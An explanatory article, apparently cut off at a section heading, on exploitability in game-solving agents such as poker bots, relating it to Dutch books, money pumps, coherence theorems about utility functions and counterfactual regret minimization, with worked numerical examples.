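# Exploitability minimization in poker and other game-solving agents, and what it shows about pressure toward coherence

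## What does it mean for an agent to be exploitable?

Exploitability is a game theory measure of how much a player stands to lose to an opponent who knows how the player behaves and tries to win as much as possible. Researchers who write programs for poker and similar games use it to evaluate their programs, and they also train the programs to minimize it, searching for a way of playing that leaves such an opponent nothing extra to win. Philosophers and economists have long studied a related idea. If a person's beliefs or preferences conflict, a clever bookmaker or trader can sometimes put together a series of deals, each of which the person accepts, that leaves the person poorer whatever happens. Both ideas involve an *exploiter*, an opponent or counterpart who aims to win as much as possible from one particular agent, which can be a person, a firm or a program.

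### Strategies and best responses

A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each available move in every situation where the player may have to choose. Rock-paper-scissors has only one such situation, so a strategy is three percentages. Suppose the winner of each round takes 1 point from the loser, and a player throws rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. An opponent who has worked out these percentages can compare three replies.

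| Reply | Wins | Loses | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 25% (against scissors) | 25% (against paper) | 0 |
| Always paper | 50% (against rock) | 25% (against scissors) | +0.25 |
| Always scissors | 25% (against paper) | 50% (against rock) | −0.25 |

Paper wins 0.25 per game on average, and mixing in any other throw lowers that average. Always throwing paper is therefore the *best response* to this player, meaning the strategy that wins the most against a given, fixed strategy. To find it, the opponent needs to know the percentages but not the next throw. Similarly, finding a best response in poker requires knowing exactly how the other side plays each hand, but not which hand it holds. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that once one side's strategy is fixed, the other side faces an ordinary problem for a single decision-maker,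 which standard search and learning methods can try to solve.

Rock-paper-scissors is a *zero-sum game*, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Two-player poker is also zero-sum if nobody takes a cut of the pot. Trade and bargaining are mostly *general-sum*, meaning that both sides can gain or lose together. If a seller would accept 8,000 for a car and a buyer would pay up to 10,000, any price in between leaves both better off. An exploiter that maximizes its own winnings in a two-player zero-sum game therefore does the agent as much harm as possible, while a buyer who wants the car has to offer a price the seller will accept.

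### Game value, equilibrium and the formula

In a finite two-player zero-sum game, the *game value* for a player is the best average result that player can guarantee no matter what the other does. In rock-paper-scissors the value is zero. A player guarantees it by choosing each move at random a third of the time, because every reply then averages zero. If both players do this, their strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, which means that neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A two-player zero-sum game may have many equilibria, but Bowling, Burch and colleagues note in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* that all of them give the players the same expected payoffs, which are the game value.

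Exploitability is the shortfall from that value. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define it as

exploitability(σ) = v − u(σ, b(σ))

where σ is the player's strategy, v the game value for that player, b(σ) the best response to σ, and u the player's average payoff. The player who favours rock earns −0.25 against its best response, so its exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25. Throwing rock every time has an exploitability of 1. The even mixture has an exploitability of zero, and a strategy with that score is unexploitable.

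An unexploitable player is safe but may not win much. Against the player who favours rock, the even mixture wins nothing on average, while always throwing paper wins 0.25 points per game. But a player who always throws paper loses a full point per game to anyone who notices and switches to scissors. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on programs that adapt to their opponents, describes the same trade-off for two-player zero-sum games in general: equilibrium play protects against the worst case but gives up some winnings, and a best response to one opponent can be highly exploitable if the model of that opponent is wrong.

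Exploitability also doesn't track playing strength in the everyday sense. Timbers and colleagues give the example of a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play. It has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. They suggest also considering how much training an exploiter needs to find the win. Match results, in turn, can understate exploitability. In Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with a six-card deck, they trained an agent with a standard reinforcement-learning method and played it against a program computed to approximate equilibrium. The agent lost by 0.72 per game, but a best response would have won about 2.39 per game against it, slightly more than against a player choosing moves at random. The near-equilibrium program won less because it wasn't designed to exploit the agent's mistakes.

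### Poker and its unit of measurement

In two-player ("heads-up") Texas hold'em, one player posts a forced bet called the small blind, the other posts a big blind twice that size, and each gets two private cards. Four rounds of betting follow, in which a player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. The dealer reveals three shared cards after the first round and one more after each of the next two. If nobody folds, the pot goes to the player who can make the best five-card hand from their two private cards and the five shared ones.

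In *limit* hold'em the rules fix the size of each bet, whereas in *no-limit* a player can bet any number of their remaining chips, which makes the game much larger. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) put limit hold'em at about 10^14 decision points and the no-limit version used in computer competitions at over 10^160.

Poker researchers measure exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/g (milli-big-blinds per game). The simplest baseline is a player who immediately folds every hand. This player loses the small blind (500 mbb) in one seat and the big blind (1,000 mbb) in the other. The players alternate seats, so the average loss is 750 mbb/g. Johanson and colleagues calculated that in limit hold'em, a player who always calls is exploitable for 1,163 mbb/g and one who always raises for 3,698 mbb/g, so both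 lose more to a best response than a player who always folds. They also cite a professional rule of thumb that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mbb/g.

Bowling and colleagues asked how low a strategy's exploitability must be before it stops mattering to a human opponent. They imagined someone who plays the best response without error for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so even over that many hands, luck can hide an edge of roughly 1 mbb/g. Bowling and colleagues therefore treat a strategy with exploitability below 1 mbb/g as a solution for practical purposes.

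In two-player limit hold'em, the dealer wins an average of between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g under perfect play, so the game value is positive for the dealer and negative for the other player. Averaging an agent's results over both seats cancels this advantage, and the agent's exploitability is then the average amount a best response wins from it per hand.

Computing that best response takes a lot of work even in the smaller game. Limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10^17 states, and a program that visited three billion a second would need ten years to visit each of them once. Johanson and colleagues reorganized the calculation to take a little over a day on 72 processors, then measured programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The least exploitable program they tested lost 135 mbb/g to its best response, though they doubted that an adversary could win that much without knowing the program's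 complete strategy. Another program, PULPO, lost 399 mbb/g to its best response but won the event that rewarded taking the most money from the whole field, because its designers had accepted some exploitability in return for better results against weak opponents.

### Dutch books

A bookmaker can exploit an agent that plays no game and only quotes prices. Suppose an agent is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it will not, and treats its confidence as a fair price. It will pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains, and another 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it stays dry. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent spends 1.20, gets 1.00 back, and loses 0.20 whatever the weather. If it priced each ticket at 0.40 instead, the bookmaker would buy both from it for 0.80 and collect 1.00. The agent avoids both losses only if its two prices add up to 1.

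A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable to an agent, that together lose it money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states that if an agent's prices break any of the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. Under the axioms, no probability is below 0 or above 1, a certain truth has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of their probabilities. Harremoës (2009), in *Dutch Books and Combinatorial Games*, traces the theorem to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and, independently, to Bruno de Finetti. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved a converse in 1955, showing that no such set exists against prices that obey the axioms, provided the kinds of bets are restricted. De Finetti called degrees of belief *coherent* when nobody can make a Dutch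 book against them.

The bets can also come one after another. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) considers a forecasting procedure that values a payoff differently now than it expects to after an update. A trader can then offer a series of contracts that the procedure rates as fair when each is offered, but that add up to a sure loss. If D is the total variation distance between the two predictive distributions, which runs from 0 to 1, the trader can extract at most a fraction D/(1 + D) of the procedure's starting wealth, or one fifth when D is 0.25.

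A sure loss of this sort is a sign of inconsistency, not inaccuracy. Someone in the Sahara who gives rain a 90% chance and dry weather a 10% chance is coherent but wrong. A bettor who knows the climate will win money from them on average, but can't be certain of winning.

### Money pumps and expected utility

Preferences can conflict in the same way as beliefs. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 and could instead have an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. Between neighbouring ranks, the academic cares more about prestige than about $500, so prefers full to associate and associate to assistant. But $1,000 outweighs prestige, so the academic prefers assistant to full. The dean charges $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant one, $20 more to swap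 that for the associate one, and a last $20 to swap back to the full one. The academic ends with the original offer and $60 less. A *money pump* is a series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent, that together leave it with what it had and less money.

An obvious objection is that an academic with any foresight would see the third swap coming. Taking the second swap leads back to the full professorship with money gone, and the academic likes that less than the assistant professorship, so the sensible course is to stop after one swap. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts the objection and redesigns the pump. The dean now begins by asking for $20 to let the academic keep the full professorship and close the matter. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer a free swap to the associate post, and after another refusal a free swap to the assistant post. The academic reasons backwards:

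- At the last offer, the academic would take the assistant post over the full one.
- At the middle offer, the real choice is therefore between associate and assistant, and the academic would take associate.
- At the first offer, the real choice is between the associate post and the full professorship minus $20. The academic prefers the second and pays.

The academic could have refused all three offers and kept the professorship without paying anything. The dean used no information that the academic lacked. The book requires this because losing to someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality.

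An *expected-utility maximizer* has no such cycles. It acts as if it gave every outcome a number, called a utility, weighted each utility by the outcome's probability, and chose the option with the highest total. For example, suppose staying dry has a utility of 1, staying dry while carrying an umbrella 0.8, and getting soaked 0. With a 30% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 and taking it scores 0.8, so the agent takes it. Preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A would require A's total to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible.

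John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences have this form if they meet four conditions. Levine (2026) lists them in *Math for AI safety*: the agent can compare any two gambles, its preferences contain no cycles, small changes in probability do not abruptly reverse them, and mixing the same third gamble into both options does not change their ranking. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives a money pump against violations of every condition except the one about small changes, for which it has only an argument that comes close. In the wide sense, an agent is *coherent* if one probability function and one utility function could together represent all its beliefs and preferences.

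### Somebody has to collect

Levine also gives a common reason for expecting real agents to be coherent. An agent with cyclic preferences will pay to trade round the cycle, and over time competition may favour agents that do not. This selection argument works only if someone is there to take the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways an incoherent agent can avoid a loss. It may never meet a clever bookmaker, or it may decline to bet. The set of bets that would guarantee its loss may depend on a logical truth too complicated for the bookmaker to know. The same inconsistent prices would give the agent a sure gain if someone placed the bets in the opposite direction.

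A machine-learning system can likewise keep an inconsistency that never raises its loss, the numerical score of its errors that training lowers. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves this for a simple case of ordinary language-model training, in which the model learns to predict text. Half of the training text comes from an author who asserts some claim and half from an author who denies it, and each has a recognizable style. A model that predicts this text perfectly will rate the claim as more likely when the question resembles the first author's style than when it resembles the second's. If style identifies the author correctly 60% of the time, the two ratings are 0.60 and 0.40. A trader who sells the model a bet on the claim at the higher price and buys it back at the lower one makes 0.20 whether or not the claim is true. Both ratings are correct predictions of what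 the authors would write, so the loss does not penalize the difference, and a larger model or more text would not remove it. Dragonevskiy proposes adding a trader to the training to compare the two ratings, which the loss never does.

A training loss can penalize an inconsistency only if something in the training exploits it. Developers of game-solving agents train them against an opponent that gains from the agent's mistakes. In some systems, exploiting those mistakes is the opponent's only purpose. These agents show what such pressure achieves when a real exploiter plays against them repeatedly, although a player without exploitable weaknesses at poker need not be coherent in the philosophers' sense. How far the pressure goes depends on what the exploiter can observe about the agent, which situations it creates, how hard it searches for a winning reply, and whether its gain has to be the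 agent's loss.

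## Is an unexploitable player the same as a coherent one?

Exploitability and incoherence can both be measured by the most an exploiter can win, and the mathematics behind the two measures is largely the same. But an agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a player with perfectly coherent beliefs may lose every round to an opponent who knows its strategy, and zero exploitability at poker doesn't prevent a player from having preferences that a trader could exploit away from the table.

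### Sure loss as a distance

In the rain example, the agent pays 0.60 for a ticket on rain and 0.60 for a ticket on dry weather, and loses 0.20 whatever happens. With two tickets of each it would lose 0.40. Because the loss grows with the size of the bets, a measure of incoherence needs to limit that size. Dragonevskiy, who uses such a measure to train language models, lets the exploiter trade one ticket in total, split between the claims in any way. Half a ticket on each costs the agent 0.60 and pays back 0.50, so the agent loses 0.10 whatever the weather.

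The nearest coherent prices are 0.50 and 0.50, and each of the agent's prices is 0.10 away from them. This match between profit and distance holds for any set of prices:

max over x of min over w of Σ xᵢ(wᵢ − qᵢ) = min over p of maxᵢ |qᵢ − pᵢ|

Here qᵢ is the agent's price for claim i, and xᵢ is the number of tickets on it that the exploiter buys, or sells if the number is negative. The sizes of these trades add up to at most 1. A ticket on claim i pays wᵢ, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. p can be any coherent set of prices. The left side is the largest guaranteed profit, and the right side is the smallest change that would make the prices coherent.

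The guaranteed profit can't exceed the distance, because nobody can win for certain against prices of 0.50 and 0.50, and moving each price by 0.10 adds at most 0.10 to what the exploiter makes on one ticket. Some set of bets does win the full distance. This follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem: in a finite two-player zero-sum game where both sides can randomize, the most one side can guarantee itself equals the least the other side can hold it to.

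Harremoës shows that the Dutch book theorem and the existence of an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games imply each other. Suppose a bookmaker picks one of the two tickets to sell to the agent at 0.60, and a second player picks the weather. The agent gains 0.40 if its ticket pays and loses 0.60 if it doesn't. If the bookmaker picks each ticket half the time, the agent loses 0.10 on average, whatever the weather. If the second player picks rain half the time, the agent loses no more than that on average, whichever ticket the bookmaker picks. The value of the game to the agent is therefore −0.10, and a negative value means that a Dutch book exists. If the value were zero or more, the second player's best mixture would be a probability distribution under which no ticket loses money on average.

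The 0.10 depends on how the stakes are limited. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, divided the sure loss by the amount one side risks. The agent risks 1.20 on two whole tickets and the bookmaker risks 0.80, so the loss of 0.20 is a sixth of the agent's risk and a quarter of the bookmaker's. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, prefer to limit each bet to one ticket and leave the total unlimited, because a limit on the total reflects only the worst inconsistency. Their method gives 0.20, which is also the smallest total change that would make the prices coherent. If the agent also priced both sides of a football result at 0.60, its score would stay at 0.10 under Dragonevskiy's limit but rise to 0.40 under theirs.

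Exploitability is also the most an exploiter can gain, but it measures lost winnings, not how far the player's strategy is from an unexploitable one. Doubling the points at stake in rock-paper-scissors doubles the exploitability of a player who favours rock, even though the player's strategy is no further from playing each move equally often.

### An observer who bets with every player

Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle extended the Dutch book from one bettor to a group of players. Their result uses *correlated equilibrium*, which the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes it as a relaxation of Nash equilibrium. Players in a Nash equilibrium randomize independently, while in a correlated equilibrium their choices can depend on a shared signal, as long as each player's choice is a best response given what it implies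 about the other players' choices.

Nau (2025), in *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, illustrates the difference with a couple who want to spend the evening together. He prefers boxing and she prefers ballet, but they can toss a coin to decide. Neither gains by ignoring the coin if the other follows it, so this is a correlated equilibrium. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, because that would require them to randomize independently, and the coin makes their choices match. If going together is worth 2 to the one who prefers the event and 1 to the other, and going separately is worth nothing, each gets 1.5 on average by following the coin. Each gets only 2/3 on average in the Nash equilibrium where both randomize.

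Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, imagined an observer who bets with all the players but doesn't play. They reasoned that a player who chooses one action over another is willing to give up the other action's payoff for the chosen one's. The player should therefore accept a bet that pays what the chosen action earns and costs what the other would have earned. The observer sets the size of each bet before play. One of their examples is a game from the economist Douglas Bernheim. Each cell of its payoff table lists the row player's payoff first.

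| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| **Middle** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

Suppose the observer makes two bets with each player who chooses an outer row or column, one for each alternative. Each bet pays the player what they earned minus what the alternative would have earned them. If they play Top and Left, the row player earned 0 and could have had 5 or 7, so loses 12 on the two bets. The column player earned 7 and could have had 5 or 0, so wins 2 + 7 = 9. The observer keeps the difference of 3. She also makes 3 at the other three corners, and 1 when exactly one player chooses an outer option. The only outcome where she makes no profit is Middle and Centre, where no money changes hands.

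Yet each player's choice could be sensible taken alone, because it follows from a coherent belief about what the other will do. The row player should choose Top if she expects Right, and Bottom if she expects Left. The column player should choose Right if he expects Bottom, and Left if he expects Top. But the players can't both be right, and the observer collects because each is betting on outguessing the other.

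Nau and McCardle proved that an outcome of a finite game is safe from this kind of arbitrage if and only if it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. As in the Dutch book theorem, either the observer has a set of bets that never loses and wins at that outcome, or some probability distribution gives that outcome positive probability and gives every accepted bet an average value of at least zero for the player who accepts it, but not both. Such a distribution is a correlated equilibrium, which by definition means that no player expects to gain by switching from any action they choose. They also proved that every finite game has at least one safe outcome.

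In his later book, Nau treats the theorem as one case of a general principle that people should not expose themselves to a sure loss. This principle gives the probability axioms for a single bettor, and in a financial market it implies that one probability distribution can account for all the prices.

But the observer may have no sure profit from an outcome even when an opponent can exploit a player's strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose each throw with equal probability. All nine pairs of throws then have positive probability, so the observer has no sure profit from any of them. She can't penalize a player for always throwing rock, even though an opponent can win every round by throwing paper.

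### Why "always rock" can be coherent

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws rock is as exploitable as the game allows, but their choice may be rational given what they believe. If they are 90% sure that the opponent will throw scissors, they should throw rock. If they also think that every throw is an independent draw with the same odds, no run of losses gives them a reason to change their mind. This player is wrong about the opponent without being inconsistent.

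Any strategy in rock-paper-scissors has a similar defence, because every throw averages zero against an opponent expected to use the even mixture, so coherence puts no limit on exploitability in this game. In other games coherence rules out some actions, and *Justifiability and Dominance* (Battigalli, 2026) gives the general condition. In a finite game, an action is a best response to some belief about the other players if and only if it is *undominated*, meaning that no other action or mixture of actions does strictly better whatever the others do. David Pearce proved this for games in 1984, and Abraham Wald had found a related result in statistics in the 1940s.

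Battigalli's example includes three actions with these payoffs:

| Action | If the opponent plays left | If the opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 4 |
| c | 2 | 2 |

No belief about what the opponent will do makes c the best choice, since a does better than c if left is at least as likely as right, and b does better than c if right is at least as likely as left. Neither a nor b alone beats c in both columns, but tossing a coin between them does, averaging 2.5 in either column.

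The proof applies the minimax theorem again, to an imaginary game in which one side picks a replacement for c to maximize the gain from switching and the other picks a belief to minimize it. If no replacement gains against every move by the opponent, then some belief leaves nothing to gain by switching. *Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies* (Zimper, 2005) extended the result to games with infinitely many options, such as a bet of any size between two limits.

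Conversely, an unexploitable strategy in a two-player zero-sum game is always a best response to some belief, such as the belief that the opponent will play its equilibrium strategy. The agent need not hold that belief, or any belief. The strategy can still include irrational choices in situations that are never reached. Within the game, then, removing exploitability guarantees a weak form of coherence, but making an agent coherent may not reduce its exploitability.

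### What the exploiter has to know

The bookmaker in the rain example needs only the agent's two prices, not a weather forecast. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, makes this part of the definition of incoherence. In her account, an agent is incoherent if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims. An agent that prices a claim and its negation at 0.60 each loses 0.20 whatever the claim is.

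An exploiter at rock-paper-scissors needs to know the other player's strategy, which is a fact about the world, and may still lose. Against the player who throws rock half the time, someone who always throws paper expects to win 2.5 points over ten rounds, but will end up behind about one time in eight. An exploiter who doesn't already know the strategy has to learn it from play, and the other player may change it in the meantime.

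Bets placed over time fall between these two cases. De Bona and Staffel describe an agent that thinks B is 80% likely and "A and B" 40% likely. To be consistent, it should give A a probability of 0.50 if it learns that B is true, but it plans to give 0.40. The bookmaker sells the agent a $1 ticket on "A and B" for $0.40, and a ticket that pays $0.40 if B is false for $0.08. If B is false, the agent has paid $0.48 and gets back $0.40. If B is true, the bookmaker buys a $1 ticket on A from the agent for $0.40, which cancels the agent's first ticket and again leaves it $0.08 down. The bookmaker profits either way, but has to know in advance that the agent plans to use 0.40. If the agent had planned to use 0.50 and slipped to 0.40 by accident, nobody could have prepared the right bets.

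The difference between a poker exploiter and an arbitrageur matters for training. A poker exploiter wins because it has a full description of its opponent's strategy, or has played against it long enough to estimate it. An arbitrageur can start with a list of prices and simple arithmetic, but it finds only contradictions and misses prices that are wrong but consistent with each other.

### The rules fix what the players want

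The rules of poker set how many chips each result is worth, and researchers build programs to win as many as possible. More chips always count as better, so a program can't prefer one amount of chips to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Zero exploitability in poker is no evidence of how a program would choose between a full, an associate and an assistant professorship, or of whether it has any preferences about them.

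Nau and McCardle's theorem has the same limit. They assume that everyone knows each player's payoffs and that each player values money in direct proportion to its amount, and they acknowledge that such complete information is unrealistic. Nau later removed the second assumption in *Arbitrage-Free Equilibria of Noncooperative Games*, which covers players who dislike risk. There, the observer needs to know only which small side bets the players would accept, not their true probabilities or utilities.

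An arbitrageur can't work out a person's probabilities and utilities from the odds they accept. Nau explains in his 2025 book that those odds reflect both how likely the person thinks an event is and how much they would value extra money if it happened. Suppose a farmer gives drought a 50% chance, and a little extra money would be worth twice as much to her in a drought. She will accept the same odds on drought as someone who thinks it is two-thirds likely and values money equally either way. Her prices for bets on drought and no drought, 0.67 and 0.33, add up to 1, so there is no Dutch book against her. Pressure from an arbitrageur would keep the farmer's prices consistent with each other without making them match her beliefs.

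### Does avoiding exploitation require a utility function?

Preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose someone prefers a job in Oslo at 52,000 to the same job at 50,000, but has no preference between either of these and a job in Lisbon. Their preferences are incomplete, because if they were exactly indifferent between Lisbon and Oslo at 50,000, the extra 2,000 would make them prefer Oslo. No single utility function can represent incomplete preferences.

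Researchers now dispute whether such gaps can survive in artificial agents. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI system would come to represent its goals as a utility function and try to maximize it, because other ways of choosing waste resources. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar case in *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities* (2019). One of his examples is a hospital deciding how much to spend on saving each life. If it spends a million dollars to save one patient but refuses to save two others for half a million each, it could save more people with the same money, even though no one is exploiting it. It can rule out such improvements only by putting a consistent value on a life. Nau and McCardle's *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (1991) had already suggested that individuals appear to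 optimize deliberately because they adapt to a market that leaves no arbitrage.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's assume completeness. They don't prove that an agent who violates one of their conditions will end up with something worse than it could have had. Money-pump arguments are meant to prove this, but Thornley argues that the one against incomplete preferences fails.

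In that pump, a person holding the Oslo job at 52,000 swaps it for the Lisbon job, then swaps Lisbon for Oslo at 50,000. Neither trade goes against a preference, but together they cost the person 2,000. As a defence, Thornley proposes never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. A person following this policy who has given up Oslo at 52,000 refuses Oslo at 50,000 and keeps the Lisbon job.

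The same policy would protect the academic whose preferences run in a circle. After paying $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant one, the academic would refuse the associate post because it is worse than the full professorship given up earlier, so the dean would collect $20 instead of $60. But the academic prefers the associate post to the assistant one, so following the policy means acting against a preference. The person in Lisbon has no preference for Oslo at 50,000 and gives up nothing by refusing it. The policy is therefore a much better defence of incomplete preferences than of cyclic ones.

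Johan Gustafsson's version of the pump rules the policy out by assuming that a rational choice depends only on the options still ahead. Someone following Thornley's policy violates this assumption, because they treat an offer differently depending on how they ended up in Lisbon. Philosophers can disagree about whether that is irrational, but a trader gains nothing from it, so the risk of exploitation alone is no reason to abandon the policy.

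Sami Petersen, another philosopher, worked out a formal rule of this kind in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). An agent using the rule compares whole plans, discards any that lead to a worse result than another available plan, and chooses freely among the rest. Petersen also argued that such a rule need not gradually force the agent to behave as if its preferences were complete. In the Oslo case, the agent can end up in Oslo at 52,000 or in Lisbon, and neither result commits it to preferring that city next time.

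An agent can also protect itself by refusing to trade at some prices. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if it rains, and the agent will buy it for 0.40 or less and sell it for 0.60 or more. It offers the same prices on a ticket that pays 1 if it stays dry. Dragonevskiy, restating a result of the statistician Peter Walley, notes that such price ranges avoid a sure loss exactly when some coherent set of prices fits inside them. Here, a price of 0.50 for each ticket fits. Ranges of 0.55 to 0.65 for both tickets would allow a sure loss, since the agent would pay 1.10 for a pair that pays 1. Harremoës points out that when an agent doesn't have to take both sides of every bet, the Dutch book theorem generally leaves a set of possible probabilities rather than a single one.

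A probability of 0.50 is consistent with every trade this agent mak, but inconsistent with some trades it refuses. The agent won't buy a bet on rain at 0.45, though it should if it thinks rain is more than 45% likely. It also won't sell one at 0.55, though it should if it thinks rain is less than 55% likely. No single probability accounts for both refusals, yet no bookmaker can guarantee that the agent loses. The agent is therefore a counterexample to the claim that only expected-utility maximizers are safe from exploitation.

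It also shows that an agent can miss a certain profit by playing safe. If someone offers the agent a ticket on rain at 0.45 and later one on dry weather at 0.45, it refuses both and misses a profit of 0.10. If it knew in advance that both offers were coming, it could plan to buy the pair. Even without notice, an agent that acted on any single probability would have bought at least one ticket.

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell used missed gains of this kind to argue that incomplete preferences tend to become complete. Suppose an official is responsible for two towns and accepts a change only if neither town loses. A coin toss will bring one of two offers, each of which gives one town 3 and takes 1 from the other. If the official refuses whichever offer comes, neither town gains anything. Accepting either would gain each town 1 on average, so an official who plans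 ahead should commit to accepting. Someone maximizing a weighted sum of the towns' interests would also accept either offer if the first town's weight were between a quarter and three quarters, and no weight would lead them to refuse both.

Nau gives the general result behind this example, which is that when a planner chooses among lotteries, a plan leaves no way to make everyone better off if and only if it maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. Omohundro and Yudkowsky are therefore right that an agent that plans ahead and wastes nothing will act, within a given problem, as if it had a utility function. But the official's weights could be anywhere in a wide range, and they needn't be the same in the next problem. Thornley and Petersen are right that an exploiter can't force the agent to settle on one set of weights. An official who refuses both offers loses nothing to anyone, and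 only competition with a less wasteful official would create pressure to change the policy.

Poker leaves much less room for this kind of caution. A player who refuses every optional bet still pays the forced ones. Since the game is zero-sum, passing up a profitable call or raise also benefits the opponent.

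## How does counterfactual regret minimization remove exploitability?

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) is an algorithm that computes nearly unexploitable strategies for poker and other games with hidden information. The program plays against itself. In each iteration, it calculates how well every available move would have done, then shifts its strategy toward the moves that would have done better. Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced CFR in 2007, and many of the strongest poker programs since then have used a version of it.

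### Regret matching

*Regret* is how much more a player would have earned by playing the best fixed alternative. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) explains it with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a player throws rock and loses 1 point to paper. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won 1 point, so the player's regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors.

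*Regret matching* chooses each move with probability proportional to its total regret so far. The player next throws rock with probability 0, paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If the player throws scissors and loses to rock, the new regrets are 1, 2 and 0. The totals become 1, 3 and 2, and the probabilities become 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

In general, after round t,

Rₜ(a) = Rₜ₋₁(a) + vₜ(a) − Σ_b σₜ(b) vₜ(b)

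σₜ₊₁(a) = max(Rₜ(a), 0) / Σ_b max(Rₜ(b), 0)

Here Rₜ(a) is the total regret for move a, vₜ(a) is what that move would have earned in round t, and σₜ(b) is the probability of playing move b. A negative total counts as zero, and if no total is positive, the player chooses each move with equal probability. The first formula compares each move's payoff with the strategy's average payoff rather than the payoff of the player's actual throw, so luck has less effect on the totals.

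Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, restate a bound by the statistician David Blackwell: after T rounds, no total regret exceeds L√(nT). L is the largest possible difference between the payoffs of two moves in one round, and n is the number of moves. The proof follows the sum of the squared positive regrets:

1. Multiply each move's positive regret by the change in its regret this round, and add up the results. The sum is always zero, because the probabilities are proportional to the same positive regrets. For example, with regrets of 0, 1 and 2, suppose the opponent throws rock. The strategy averages −1/3, so the regrets change by 1/3, 4/3 and −2/3, and 0 × 1/3 + 1 × 4/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0.
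2. The sum of squares therefore grows by no more than the squares of the changes. In the example it grows from 5 to 7⅓.
3. Each change is at most L, so the sum of squares grows by at most nL² per round and is at most nL²T after T rounds.
4. No single regret can exceed the square root of that sum, which is L√(nT).

The average regret per round is then at most L√(n/T), so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. In rock-paper-scissors, where L is 2 and n is 3, the bound is 0.1 points after 1,200 rounds and 0.05 after 4,800.

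A player using regret matching can still be exploited in a single round. An opponent who does the same calculation after the first loss knows that the next throw will be paper or scissors, and can win 1/3 of a point on average by throwing rock. Neller and Lanctot warn that such an opponent could keep exploiting the player. But the regret bound holds whatever the opponent does. The payoffs of the three throws add up to zero in every round, so some fixed throw always at least breaks even in hindsight. The player's average loss per round therefore can't stay above 2√(3/T), so it shrinks toward zero even against this opponent.

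### Why low regret means low exploitability

When both players in a two-player zero-sum game have low regret, their average strategies are nearly unexploitable. If player 1 earns an average of A per round over T rounds, player 2 earns an average of −A. We write ε₁ and ε₂ for their average regrets.

1. By the definition of regret, player 1's best fixed strategy would have earned A + ε₁ per round against the strategies that player 2 used.
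2. Playing a fixed strategy against each of those strategies in turn earns the same on average as playing it against their average. A best response to player 2's average strategy therefore earns A + ε₁.
3. In the same way, a best response to player 1's average strategy earns player 2 −A + ε₂, which leaves player 1 with A − ε₂.
4. Player 1 can guarantee the game value v against any strategy, so v is at most A + ε₁. The exploitability of player 1's average strategy is v − (A − ε₂), which is therefore at most ε₁ + ε₂.

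The exploitability of player 2's average strategy is A + ε₁ − v, so the two exploitabilities add up to ε₁ + ε₂. This argument requires one player's gains to equal the other's losses, so it fails in general-sum games and in games with more than two players.

The second step also shows that each player acts as the other's exploiter, with full knowledge of the strategy it faces, although CFR has no separate exploiting agent. A player's total regret compares its results with those of every fixed alternative, and the best alternative is a best response to the other player's average strategy. Player 1's regret is therefore how much more an exploiter would have won against player 2. If it is close to zero, player 1 has already won about as much as any exploiter could.

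### From one decision to a whole game

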